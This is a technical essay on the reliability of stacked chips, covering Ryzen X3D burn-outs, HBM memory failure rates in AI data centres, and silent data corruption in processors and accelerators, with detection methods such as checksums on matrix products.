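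Tom's Hardware's *Destroyed Ryzen 7000X3D CPU Pin Analysis Raises More Questions* reports that, in one burnt processor, all the damaged contacts supplied the cores, not the circuits that run on the SoC voltage. Excess SoC voltage could still explain this if the damage it caused led to a short circuit in the core supply, but that sequence is an inference.

Gamers Nexus also sent a burnt processor to an outside laboratory. The laboratory's methods included acoustic microscopy, X-rays, a CT scan and electron microscopy of a cross-section, according to Gamers Nexus' *The Truth About AMD's CPU Failures*. AnandTech reports that the laboratory couldn't determine the cause and left open several possible manufacturing defects. The heat had already destroyed much of the evidence.

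None of these investigations identified the hybrid bond as the cause. AnandTech theorized that a stacked chip might be more fragile under excess voltage, but noted that Ryzen 7000 processors without stacked cache had burnt out too. Failure rates for each kind would help test the theory, but AMD mentioned only a "limited number of reports".

Better screening of the bonds would probably not have prevented the failures, since AMD and Gamers Nexus attribute them to how the boards powered processors that weren't defective. A voltage limit protects a chip only if the firmware enforces it. AnandTech tested one ASRock board whose early firmware let a user set the SoC voltage to 2.5 V, nearly twice the later cap.

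Later burn-outs had more than one cause. Burke and colleagues examined a destroyed chip of a newer model, the 9800X3D, and concluded that its owner had probably installed it about 1 mm out of position, which connected power pins to ground. Other 9800X3D failures occurred disproportionately on ASRock boards. According to KitGuru's *AMD comments on recent complaints of AM5 CPU burnout*, a firmware update with new voltage and power settings reportedly solved the problem for most affected owners.

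## Failures of stacked memory in data centres

AI accelerators have used HBM since 2016, several years before any used hybrid-bonded logic, so HBM has the longest field record of any stacked part. Operators can tell from their logs how often factory tests miss HBM faults, but rarely what physically caused them.

### What goes wrong in a stack

An HBM2 stack has four or eight DRAM chips above its base die, joined by microbumps and through-silicon vias. Bending stiffness is proportional to the cube of thickness, so grinding a DRAM chip from 775 to 40 µm makes it about 7,000 times easier to bend. As the chip cools, the wiring on one face shrinks more than the silicon, which warps the thin chip. Bumps near its edge may then fail to join, or join under tension and crack after months of heating and cooling. A cracked bump may lose contact only at certain temperatures, causing intermittent errors.

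The effect of a faulty via depends on what it carries. A broken data via corrupts the same bit positions in every block that passes through it. A broken address via can make the memory open the wrong row, so all the returned data is wrong. A weak power via lowers the voltage for many cells.

The bottom of the stack gets hottest because the base die gives off heat and the cooler is at the top. The stack can also have any of the faults of ordinary DRAM, such as weak cells and faulty row drivers.

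### Factory tests and spare lanes

The memory maker first tests the DRAM chips while they are still on the wafer, and replaces bad rows and columns with spares. This catches most faulty cells, but thinning and stacking can later do new damage. The maker therefore tests the finished stack using circuits in the base die, because probes can't reach the joints inside. After the stack is mounted beside the processor, another test checks the connections between the two.

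A stack with a broken data connection may still be usable, because HBM has spare lanes. The circuits at both ends shift the signals by one position to skip the broken lane and use the spare. But each group of lanes has very few spares, and a bump that is only cracked may pass testing.

### Error-correcting codes

Once the accelerator is in service, error-correcting codes check every read. The memory stores extra check bits with the data, and a mismatch between them shows which bit is wrong. To correct one wrong bit among 64, r check bits must distinguish "no error" from an error in any of the 64 + r positions:

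2ʳ ≥ 64 + r + 1

The smallest solution is r = 7, since 128 is more than 72. An eighth check bit lets the code detect two wrong bits, though it can't correct them. Three or more wrong bits can look like a single error, so the code may flip a correct bit without reporting a failure.

Stacked memory often has several wrong bits at once, so newer error-correcting codes treat a group of neighbouring bits as one symbol. Correcting a symbol takes two symbols' worth of check bits, one to locate the error and one to work out the right value. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon et al., 2026) reports that the codes inside HBM3 can correct a 16-bit symbol, with check bits equal to 12.5% of the data. For a 256-bit block, that is 32 check bits, or two symbols. But a faulty driver for part of a row can corrupt 32 bits, which would take 64 check bits to correct.

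The codes inside the memory also can't correct errors that arise later, as the data travels through the vias and bumps. The GPU has its own code for these errors, with 16 check bits per block, but in the H100 it corrects only one wrong bit. Each HBM3 data lane carries eight bits of every block, so a single broken lane can corrupt more bits than the GPU can correct.

Servers with ordinary DRAM can keep working after an entire memory chip fails because they spread each word over many chips. A GPU fetches each block from a single device, which is why *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* calls protection against the loss of a whole device expensive and impractical.

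The harm from an uncorrected error depends on which bit it hits. In a 16-bit number format common in AI, flipping one bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping another changes it by less than 1%. Ko and colleagues injected random flips into Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped noticeably when one bit in 10 billion was wrong, or about 13 bits across all the weights. At one in a billion, the model did no better than guessing.

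One proposed code protects the approximate size of each number instead of every bit. If a number is badly wrong, the GPU replaces it with a typical value from the correct range. In simulations, this method tolerated up to 64 wrong bits in a block without extra check bits. The repaired number is only approximate, so the memory would keep an exact code for other data.

### Taking bad memory out of use

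NVIDIA lists three mechanisms for limiting the damage when the codes can't correct an error. Error containment stops the application that received the bad data and lets the others continue. On GPUs older than the A100, one such error affected every running workload, according to NVIDIA's *Error Containment*. Page retirement, which NVIDIA calls page offlining, stops software from using the affected block of memory. Row remapping swaps the faulty row for a spare at the next reset, up to 512 times per GPU on the A100 and H100.

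| Defence | Faults it handles | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test before stacking | Bad cells, rows and columns | Damage from thinning and stacking |
| Test after stacking | Broken vias and bumps | Cracks that still conduct |
| Spare lanes | A few broken data connections | Power vias, joints that fail only at times |
| Code inside HBM3 | Up to 16 neighbouring bits | Larger faults, vias and bumps |
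| Code in the GPU | One wrong bit per block, from any cause | Most broken lanes |
| Page retirement and row remapping | Small areas that have gone bad | Faults that cross thousands of rows |

None of the mechanisms in the last row saves the job that was using the bad data. A contained HBM error can kill a process but leave the GPU usable, and *Leto* (2026), a system for restarting training jobs, relies on this. It cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures of all kinds.

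### Meta's training runs

The best-known field record, published in 2024, comes from Meta's training of the Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. According to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, there were 419 unexpected interruptions in the 54 days of training that Meta reported on. Meta attributed 148 of them to GPU faults and 72 to HBM3.

Memory failures therefore stopped the job about once every 18 hours, but they were still rare per GPU. The run accumulated 21.2 million GPU-hours, so 72 interruptions come to about 3,400 FIT per GPU, or one every 34 years of operation.

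*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. HBM3 was the largest single cause of interruptions, with 155 of 678. Its share had risen from 17% in the Llama 3 run to 23% because Meta had reduced other failures, especially faulty GPU computation. The memory itself had not become less reliable. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which, with eight GPUs in each server, puts HBM3 failures at about 2,700 FIT per GPU. This is slightly less than in the Llama 3 run, though the difference could be chance.

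Memory's share of faults also differs between companies for reasons that have little to do with the memory itself. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites ByteDance data in which memory errors caught by error-correcting codes made up 38.9% of faults. In the paper's own cluster of 504 GPUs, the most common faults were in NVLink, the connection between GPUs.

Even within one company, failure rates don't scale in proportion to the number of GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure of some kind every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, while scaling up the rate from the 32,000-GPU job would give about one every 50 minutes. Restarting everything took up to 10 minutes, which left 44% of the time for training. Meta's new method restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the failed one, which raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

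### Comparing the A100 and the H100

*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, over 11.7 million GPU-hours. The A100s averaged 283,271 hours between uncorrectable memory errors and the H100s averaged 88,768, so the newer H100s had 3.2 times the error rate per GPU.

Most of the gap comes from the H100's larger memory. Each H100 on Delta has 96 gigabytes of HBM3, and each A100 has 40 gigabytes of the older HBM2e. Per gigabyte, the H100's rate is 117 FIT and the A100's is 88 FIT, so the H100's is only 33% higher.

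Even that difference is uncertain, because the rates are based on 24 errors in the H100s and 34 in the A100s. If the errors were independent, the H100's true rate per gigabyte could be from 0.8 to 2.2 times the A100's, at 95% confidence. Errors often come in bursts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The H100's higher rate per GPU is much more certain, with a range of about 1.9 to 5.4 times the A100's.

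The study also followed the A100s for 895 days but the H100s for only their first 146 days in regular service, when weak units are most likely to fail. *Story of Two GPUs* suggests that lower signalling voltages and poorer heat removal from more stacks may also have made the H100's memory less reliable. The data can't separate these effects from the effect of age.

The uncorrectable errors on the two models were mostly of different kinds. The study counts either a double-bit error or two single-bit errors at the same address as uncorrectable. On the A100s, 33 of the 34 uncorrectable errors were repeated single-bit errors, while 17 of the 24 on the H100s were double-bit errors. HBM3's internal error-correcting code probably explains much of this difference, because it corrects small errors before the GPU can detect them. If so, the H100's raw memory cells could be considerably less reliable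 than they appear in this comparison.

The H100s' repair mechanisms limited the damage from 22 of 24 uncorrectable errors (92%). With so few errors, the true rate could be as low as 73%. The 22 include errors that ended the job but left the GPU usable. In one case, containment ended a user's job and the server then needed a two-minute reboot. Row remapping failed eight times on the H100s, which the study attributes to a lack of spare rows, and never on the A100s. The H100 has 2.4 times as much memory as the A100 but the same number of spare rows, 512.

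### How the definition changes the rate

*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares Delta with two other US supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter, using logs that cover 10,693 GPUs and 67.8 million GPU-hours. Polaris's rate of double-bit errors was about 2,600 times Delta's.

Nearly all of that gap comes from bursts of errors. Polaris recorded 39,837 double-bit errors in only 44 events, and Delta recorded nine in two events. Polaris had about 11 times as many events per GPU-hour as Delta. Only events matter to a user, because the first double-bit error stops the program. Delta's two events are too few for a precise rate, and nearly half the GPUs in its log were A40s, which don't have HBM.

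The table puts the main field studies on a common scale. Meta's GPUs are assumed to have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Perlmutter's an average of 46.

| Fleet | Event counted | Events | FIT per GPU | FIT per gigabyte | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | Uncorrectable error | 34 | 3,500 | 88 | *Story of Two GPUs* |
| Delta, H100 | Uncorrectable error | 24 | 11,300 | 117 | *Story of Two GPUs* |
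| Polaris, A100 | Double-bit event | 44 | 3,000 | 75 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Perlmutter, A100 | Double-bit event | 77 | 1,700 | 37 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Job interruption | 72 | 3,400 | 42 | 3DTested |
| Meta, later job | Job interruption | 155 | 2,700 | 34 | Salpekar and colleagues |

Delta's H100s have nearly three times the memory failure rate per gigabyte of Meta's H100s in the Llama 3 run. This gap is much larger than the one between the H100s and A100s on Delta. Part of the difference between the Delta and Meta H100s must come from counting different things, since an uncorrectable error in memory that no job is using doesn't interrupt anything.

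These rates allow a rough estimate for larger memories. If the 288 gigabytes of HBM4 in NVIDIA's Rubin failed at 34 to 117 FIT per gigabyte, a cluster of 10,000 of these GPUs would have a memory failure every 3 to 10 hours. HBM4 may fail more or less often than this, and no operator has yet published a rate for it.

### Faulty cells or faulty joints

*Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), from Xiamen University and Huawei, is the largest detailed study of HBM errors. It covers logs from more than 60,000 HBM2 stacks in 19 data centres over 27 months. Uncorrectable errors that needed immediate action occurred in 229 stacks, or about 0.4%. Counting each of these stacks as one failure gives a rate of about 190 FIT per stack.

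The logs also contain 466 million corrected errors, all from only 808 stacks. Ko and colleagues cite 35 errors per memory chip per month for this fleet and 0.07 for ByteDance's ordinary DRAM. They describe the 500-fold gap as a sign of how severe HBM's problems are, but caution that HBM's higher bandwidth could inflate the count. The gap is poor evidence that HBM develops 500 times as many faults, because a single stuck cell can produce thousands of errors if a program keeps reading it.

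Their estimate of progress since HBM2 has a similar weakness. They put the rate of uncorrectable errors at 5,600 FIT per chip for Huawei's HBM2 and 90 for the HBM3 in Meta's Llama 3 run. The HBM2 figure matches a count of all 52,631 uncorrectable errors in Huawei's logs, but 49,297 of those came from periodic memory scans, which can log the same fault repeatedly. The HBM3 figure counts job interruptions. If each affected Huawei stack is counted once, the rate for HBM2 is about 24 FIT per chip, which is lower than the rate for HBM3.

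Wu and colleagues looked for signs of via faults in the pattern of errors. DRAM cells lie in grids called banks, and half of the faulty banks had errors in just one cell, which suggests an ordinary cell fault. Another 29% had errors mainly along columns, and only 5% mainly along rows. In conventional DRAM, row patterns are more common than column patterns. The team suspects that broken vias caused the column errors, but notes that a faulty sense amplifier can produce the same pattern.

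Two of the study's other results count against vias as the main cause. Only about 13% of the bank groups with errors had errors in more than one bank, although several banks usually share a data via and a broken one should cause errors in all of them. The lower half of the stack was also 20% more prone to errors than the upper half, although broken joints should mostly affect the upper chips, whose signals cross more joints.

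Wu and colleagues suggest that the lower chips fail more because they are hotter. Evidence from other fleets is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found at most a weak correlation between temperature and memory errors. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) studied the 27,648 older V100 GPUs in the Summit supercomputer. They linked double-bit errors to high power use but found no significant link to higher temperatures. Neither result rules out heat as a cause, because the GPUs that Zhu and colleagues studied were water-cooled and averaged only 29 to 38 °C, and a reading for a whole GPU can miss a hot chip at the bottom of a stack.

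Row remapping is poorly suited to column faults, whatever their cause, because a fault along one column can affect thousands of rows and the GPU has only 512 spare rows.

### Warning signs

Operators would like to replace failing memory before it stops a job, and corrected errors give them some warning. On Perlmutter, 29 of the 35 GPUs with double-bit errors also had single-bit errors, often on the same day. But 344 GPUs had single-bit errors, so an operator who replaced all of them would have discarded about eleven sound GPUs for each one that went on to have a double-bit error.

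Wu and colleagues trained models to predict uncorrectable errors in a memory bank from the bank's corrected errors. Only about 22% of the alarms were right, and the models caught 15% of the uncorrectable errors. Most banks with uncorrectable errors had no corrected errors. Gu, Gu and colleagues studied more than 80,000 HBM stacks in AI training systems and also found that predictions based on past errors were ineffective, because errors came in sudden bursts.

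The first uncorrectable error is a much better warning of the next. In banks with more than one uncorrectable error, the next error followed within an hour 83% of the time. Operators can therefore prevent many repeat failures by retiring the memory immediately after the first, but they usually won't be able to predict the first one.

### What field data add to factory data

Field logs reveal failure rates that factory tests are too small to measure. The Llama 3 interruptions amount to about 680 FIT for each of an H100's five memory stacks. A maker testing 1,000 such stacks for 1,000 hours under the same conditions would have about an even chance of seeing no failures. Meta's run covered more than 100 times as many stack-hours, with real workloads, temperatures and power surges.

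The maker knows each stack's production batch, its test results, and how many spare rows and lanes it has already used. An analyst with both sets of records could check whether stacks with repaired lanes fail sooner, or whether one batch causes most of the errors. Oles and colleagues suggest that manufacturing variability contributed to the errors on Summit, but an analyst can't trace that variability to a production step from error logs alone.

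Operators rarely publish such details and often give only relative failure rates. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes Meta's experience with AMD's MI350X, which has both HBM and hybrid-bonded computing chips. The rate of training failures has more than halved from its peak, after Meta dealt with problems that included HBM errors and faulty memory access across the package's chips. Outsiders can't convert this relative drop into FIT or tell whether any of the failures began in a bond.

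To find out how many memory failures stacking causes, a laboratory would have to cut open failed stacks and look for cracked bumps and voids in the vias. Without published results from such work, a buyer can use field data to bound the total failure rate but not the share due to stacking.

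## Processors that pass their tests and still compute wrongly

Error-correcting codes can protect stored data because the memory keeps check bits beside it. Ordinary arithmetic has no check bits for its results. If a processor adds two numbers wrongly, it stores the wrong sum with valid check bits, so later reads don't detect the mistake. *Cores that don't count* (2021) points out that most system software relies on a broken processor stopping. A processor that silently corrupts data keeps running and leaves nothing in the error log.

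### How Meta, Google and Alibaba found faulty processors

Meta, then called Facebook, began investigating silent corruption in 2018. In the case it published in 2021, a program calculated each file's size with a power function before decompressing it. Occasionally the result was zero, so the program skipped the file and a database lost data. According to the engineers' account, quoted in *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), they logged every step on every machine until they traced the problem to one server, whose error logs had recorded no errors. Core 59 of its processor always computed 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, although it computed 1.1 to the power 52 correctly. The engineers reduced the code that triggered the fault from 430,000 lines to 60. By then Meta had found hundreds of processors that corrupted data.

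At Google, a data-analysis system started giving wrong answers after a harmless change to a software library. The new version relied more on some rarely used instructions, which a few machines executed incorrectly. Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. One core made a consistent mistake when encrypting data and reversed it when decrypting, so the data came out correctly unless a different core decrypted it.

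Neither company gave an exact rate. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million processors in Alibaba's data centres over 32 months and found that 361 per million corrupted data. The rate ranged from 8 to 929 per million across nine processor designs, and newer designs were no better.

Google has since published its own figures in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates that about 5,000 chips per million have a manufacturing defect that the factory tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. The team treats these rates as lower bounds because its tests are incomplete. Alibaba's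 rate may be lower partly because it counted only processors whose maker had confirmed the fault.

### Why factory tests missed the faults

A factory can't test a chip on every input. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 10²² years. Chip makers instead choose patterns that reveal common defects. Test programs that run for hours would find more defects, but chip makers often regard more than several minutes of testing per chip as impractical.

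Google sent fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to their makers for analysis. Of these, 29% failed tests they had once passed, so they had degraded since leaving the factory despite burn-in. Another 28% had defects that the factory tests didn't cover, and 7% were damaged on the way back. For the remaining 36%, the maker couldn't reproduce the fault. Google chose chips that looked worth analysing, so these shares may not hold for all its defective chips.

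A maker may fail to reproduce a fault because it appears only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues studied 27 faulty processors closely, and in six of them the error rate rose exponentially with temperature, even within the permitted range. One processor failed a particular test only above 59 °C, and days of testing at lower temperatures found nothing. Another had a core that made mistakes only when neighbouring cores were busy, because they all shared a cooler. Higher load also raised the error rate when the team held the temperature almost constant.

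### Which 3D defects could have the same effect

Most of the processors in these reports were flat chips, so their failure rates can't be applied directly to stacks. A reader comment on *Unreliability At Scale* quotes a passage from John Markoff's *Tiny Chips, Big Headaches* that lists three-dimensional chips among the causes Google's engineers suggested, but the passage gives no data. The link between 3D defects and silent corruption is therefore an inference from how the defects behave.

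Small delays, such as those caused by voids in vias, are the most likely cause of these wrong results, because a late signal can leave a wrong bit without raising an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Intel and two universities that identified narrow timing margins as the main source of silent corruption in CPUs.

Voltage drop and local heat can also make signals arrive late, and both get worse when other layers are busy. A layer between two busy layers is much like Alibaba's core with the busy neighbours, except that the heat has a shorter path to reach it.

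These effects can also combine. Suppose a signal has 1 nanosecond to arrive and normally takes 0.90. A void in a via adds 0.05, a voltage drop makes the whole path 4% slower, and heat slows it by another 2%. With any two of these, the signal still arrives on time, but with all three it takes 1.008 nanoseconds and arrives late. The chip would pass a factory test that ran it hot but didn't reproduce the voltage drop of a real workload.

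To confirm the link, engineers would have to trace a wrong result to a particular via or layer. Fleet operators replace most defective chips without a full diagnosis, so they could already have such cases without knowing it.

### Silent corruption in AI accelerators

Google added checks to thousands of AI training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. Known-defective accelerators produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked time, or about one every 45 days. If one accelerator in 1,000 were defective, a cluster of 10,000 would have ten, and at that median rate would produce a wrong output every four or five days.

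Alibaba's faulty processors made errors much more often than Google's accelerators, more than once a minute in about half of the failing tests. But Alibaba measured that rate while repeating a test already known to trigger the fault, whereas Google's accelerators were doing ordinary work.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two reports from large training runs. Google estimated that silent corruption affected its Gemini training every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, or about 280 FIT per GPU, compared with 3,400 for memory. The true rate was probably higher, because Meta could count only the corruption it noticed.

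### Training on nodes known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty nodes (servers with several accelerators) that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on a faulty node and a healthy one at the same time. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation so that healthy nodes produced identical results down to the last bit, and any difference therefore came from the faulty hardware.

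The researchers first corrected each wrong intermediate result before it could spread. Three of the fifteen nodes made no mistakes under these conditions. On the worst node, 2.9% of the values from the forward attention calculation, which relates each token to the others, were wrong. On the least error-prone of the twelve that did make mistakes, every type of calculation had an error rate below one in 100 trillion.

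Next, they let errors spread within a training step but restored the correct weights afterward. The resulting error in the gradient, which determines how the weights change, never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

When Ma and colleagues stopped correcting any errors, the faulty nodes' weights drifted steadily away from the healthy node's, yet the training loss (the usual measure of progress) stayed nearly identical. One node matched the healthy one for 450 steps and then drifted quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar rates, although some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly triggers the difference, which training itself then amplifies.

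They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on six question-answering tasks. The table leaves out two runs that ended with 0% accuracy. "Disagreement" is the share of test questions on which a model's prediction differed from that of the model trained on the healthy node.

| Task | Accuracy, healthy node | Accuracy, faulty nodes | Largest disagreement, faulty nodes | Disagreement from reshuffling the data |
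|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 89.7–90.8% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 34.5–38.6% | 42.2% | 56.8% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 84.2–88.3% | 21.5% | 14.6% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 83.4–87.1% | 17.4% | 18.7% |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 89.9–90.8% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| RACE | 87.5% | 87.1–88.1% | 7.0% | 10.0% |

Of the 90 runs on faulty nodes, 28 produced a model whose predictions exactly matched those of the healthy node's model. Another 60 produced a working model with some different predictions. The remaining two runs, on the same node, produced ruined models. In that node's CosmosQA run, the loss jumped near the end of training and the model had no time to recover. Other runs had similar jumps midway through training and recovered.

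Ma and colleagues say the disagreement was no larger than shuffling the training data differently would cause. That is true for five of the tasks, but on ScienceQA six of the nodes showed more disagreement than that. Models with similar accuracy can also give different answers to many questions. One node's MathQA model scored within half a percentage point of the healthy node's but gave different answers to 42% of the questions.

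Each of these models trained entirely on one faulty node. A large job would dilute one node's errors among thousands of healthy nodes, but it would also run for much longer. Because every faulty node had failed a test, the study can't show the effects of faults that the tests miss.

Later studies have injected artificial faults. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that errors in the parts of attention that determine which tokens matter to each other caused more lasting damage than errors elsewhere that changed the loss more at first. Frequent faults prevented unprotected training from converging. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) points out that most earlier experiments simulated brief, one-off errors, so the cumulative effect of permanent defects on training is still poorly understood.

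### What a broken GPU's wrong numbers look like

Tung and colleagues, from Duke University and NVIDIA, simulated part of a data-centre GPU gate by gate. They fixed one signal at a time at 0 or 1 while the GPU ran small arithmetic programs. The experiments took more than three million hours of simulator time. When a fault had any effect, it silently corrupted the results in about 47% of cases and made the GPU hang or report an error in the rest.

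| Type of wrong value | Share of corrupted values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Wrong but plausible number | 48.3% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.0% |

Software often checks for infinities and "not a number" (a special code for an invalid result) because they are easy to recognise, but this check would miss almost all of these wrong values. Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing units, mostly by leaving zeros in place of results.

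Fewer than 40% of the nonzero corrupted values had only one wrong bit, compared with 72 to 98% in earlier reports on CPUs. Flipping one random bit is therefore a poor way to imitate a permanently damaged GPU. The simulation used stuck signals, not small delays. Tung and colleagues expect delays to cause similar patterns because the errors would travel along the same paths, but they didn't test this.

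### Effects on safety-relevant workloads

A test can miss damage that occurs during inference, as an experiment with a medical language model shows. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes flipping bits in OpenBioLLM, a model with 8 billion weights, as it answered 43 medical exam questions that it normally got right. Each flip hit an accumulator, the running total in a matrix calculation. Flipping bit 10 changes the total by 1,024, while flipping bit 30 changes it by about a billion.

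Flips in bits 0 to 23 had no effect. In 86 trials with flips in bits 24 to 31, the chosen answer became wrong in five (5.8%), but the generated text changed in 73 (84.9%). The model gives its answer letter early, before the error builds up over later tokens. A safety evaluation that scored only the letter would have missed most of these changes, though some of them may be harmless. With so few trials, the true share of wrong answers could be from about 2.5 to 13%, at 95% confidence.

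A hardware fault during an evaluation could also make a model look safer than it is. If an evaluator tests whether a model can help with a dangerous task, a corrupted answer will probably look like inability. Repeating the evaluation on different machines would expose many such errors. A harder problem is that a model that passes on healthy hardware may later run on a faulty accelerator that the evaluator never tested.

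The effect of a fault on a harmful-content classifier depends on how the software uses the score. Many classifiers convert a raw score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a fault replaces s with zero, the probability becomes 0.5 for every affected message. A service that blocks messages above 0.8 would let all of them through, while one that blocks above 0.3 would block them all, including the harmless ones.

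In standard floating-point arithmetic, any "greater than" or "less than" comparison with "not a number" is false. If a message's score is "not a number", software that blocks only scores above the limit would therefore let the message through. Allowing only scores below the limit is safer, because the software would then block the message.

In a vehicle's perception system, a lasting defect may be worse than a particle strike. At 30 frames per second, a strike that spoils one frame affects about a metre of travel at 108 km/h, and the software can often fill the gap using the frames before and after it. A defective circuit may make the same mistake frame after frame, so comparing neighbouring frames wouldn't reveal it.

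Alibaba's data come from CPUs, but they give a rough idea of how large the mistakes could be. About 80% of the errors in 32-bit floating-point numbers changed the value by less than 5%. An error of that size would misplace an obstacle 40 metres away by less than 2 metres. But 40% of the errors in 32-bit integers changed the value by more than 100%. If such an integer held the number of detected objects, the vehicle could lose track of some of them.

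### Testing the fleet

Operators test processors again before and during use. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) describes two methods used at Meta: Fleetscanner, which tests servers while they are out of production, and Ripple, which tests them in production. According to Data Center Knowledge, production tests find 70% of the fleet's corruption within 15 days. Only the out-of-production tests find the rest, and each machine undergoes those about every six months. If a fault that only these tests can find began at a random time, it would go undetected for about three months on average, even if the next test were certain to catch it.

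Google recorded how it found the defective machines on one large server platform.

| How Google found the fault | Defective machines per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 479 | 12% |
| Tests after deployment | 1,099 | 29% |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 1,886 | 49% |
| Checks built into applications | 393 | 10% |

At Google, tests of any kind found only 41% of defects, while Alibaba's tests before production found 90% of its faulty processors. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Google counted every kind of defect and Alibaba counted only processors that failed its tests for silent corruption. Corruption still occurred in Alibaba's services despite the tests.

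Longer tests take accelerators out of use for longer, so it helps to choose the tests well. In one production environment at Alibaba, 560 of the 633 test programs never detected a fault. Wang and colleagues propose giving more time to the programs that have detected faults before. They also propose reducing a processor's workload when the processor gets too hot, which prevents some errors that only a long, hot test would reveal. Doing this on a stacked chip would require temperature readings from every layer.

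### Running the work twice

An operator can run the same calculation on two processors and compare the results, which roughly doubles the computation. A mismatch doesn't show which result is wrong, so correcting the error by majority vote requires a third processor and triples the original computation. The software must also keep the order of operations the same on every processor, because adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digits even on healthy hardware.

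If one accelerator in 1,000 is faulty and faults are independent, the chance that two accelerators running the same computation are both faulty is one in a million, and both would have to make the same mistake for the error to go undetected. But faults aren't always independent. In about half of Alibaba's faulty processors, the defect affected every core, so two copies on one chip could both be wrong. The encryption fault Google reported would pass any check that encrypted and decrypted on the same core. Two layers of a 3D chip may share power wiring and heat, so running the copies in separate packages is safer. Even then, both copies will give the same wrong answer if they read the same corrupted input or the packages have the same design error.

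Large training jobs can check for errors with less extra computation. They often run many copies of the model on different data, and Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare copy that repeats the work of one of the others, switching to a different one at each step. With 100 copies, this adds about 1% more computation and could check each copy once every 100 steps. But if a faulty copy made an error in only one step in 1,000, the spare would take about 100,000 steps on average to catch an error, and about 100 errors would have entered the training by then.

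Another approach is to recompute the latest training step only when a weight update looks suspicious. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) tested this in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, and it effectively limited the damage in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. The method depends on the error being visible in the update, and some of the drift on Ma and colleagues' faulty nodes came from very small errors.

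### Checksums on matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of matrix multiplication, which has a much cheaper check. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Their product is

AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of AB add up to 62 and 72. The processor can also get these sums without using AB. It adds up the columns of A, which gives [4 6], and multiplies that row by B:

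4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the check catches it.

A similar check on the rows gives expected sums of 41 and 93. The second row adds up to 101, which is also 8 too high, so the wrong entry must be in the second row and second column. Subtracting 8 corrects it.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and the column check adds only n², which is 0.02% more for n = 4,096. The actual overhead is higher because the processor also has to read the matrices and add up their entries, but this is still far less work than doing everything twice.

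The checks can miss errors that cancel each other out. If the 22 became 20 and the 50 became 52, the second column would still add up to 72. The row check would catch this pair, but four errors at the corners of a rectangle can cancel in both the rows and the columns.

The check also misses errors already present in the input. Suppose the 4 in A has become 5. The product is then [19 22; 50 58], with column sums of 69 and 80. The checksum uses the same wrong A, so it also predicts 69 and 80. The last entry is again 58 instead of 50, but this time the check passes.

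The check must also allow for rounding error, because floating-point sums are rarely exact. The usual allowance assumes that n times the rounding unit (the relative spacing of numbers in the format) is no more than 0.01. With n = 4,096, this product is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but 32 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training. When Ma and colleagues tried the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy nodes. Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because its sums are exact.

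Even with 32-bit numbers, the check flagged errors frequently on only one of the faulty nodes, and few or none on the others. Ma and colleagues suggest that many errors were smaller than the rounding allowance or happened outside the matrix products. The extra checking may also have left the accelerators less busy, making errors rarer during the test. The researchers conclude that repeating the calculation may be the best way to detect silent corruption reliably.

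## What a standard qualification test proves about a stacked accelerator

A chip's maker normally has to qualify it by stress-testing a sample before an operator can test it in a fleet. Many makers follow JESD47, a test plan from the standards body JEDEC. JEDEC published the current revision, *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits*, in August 2025.

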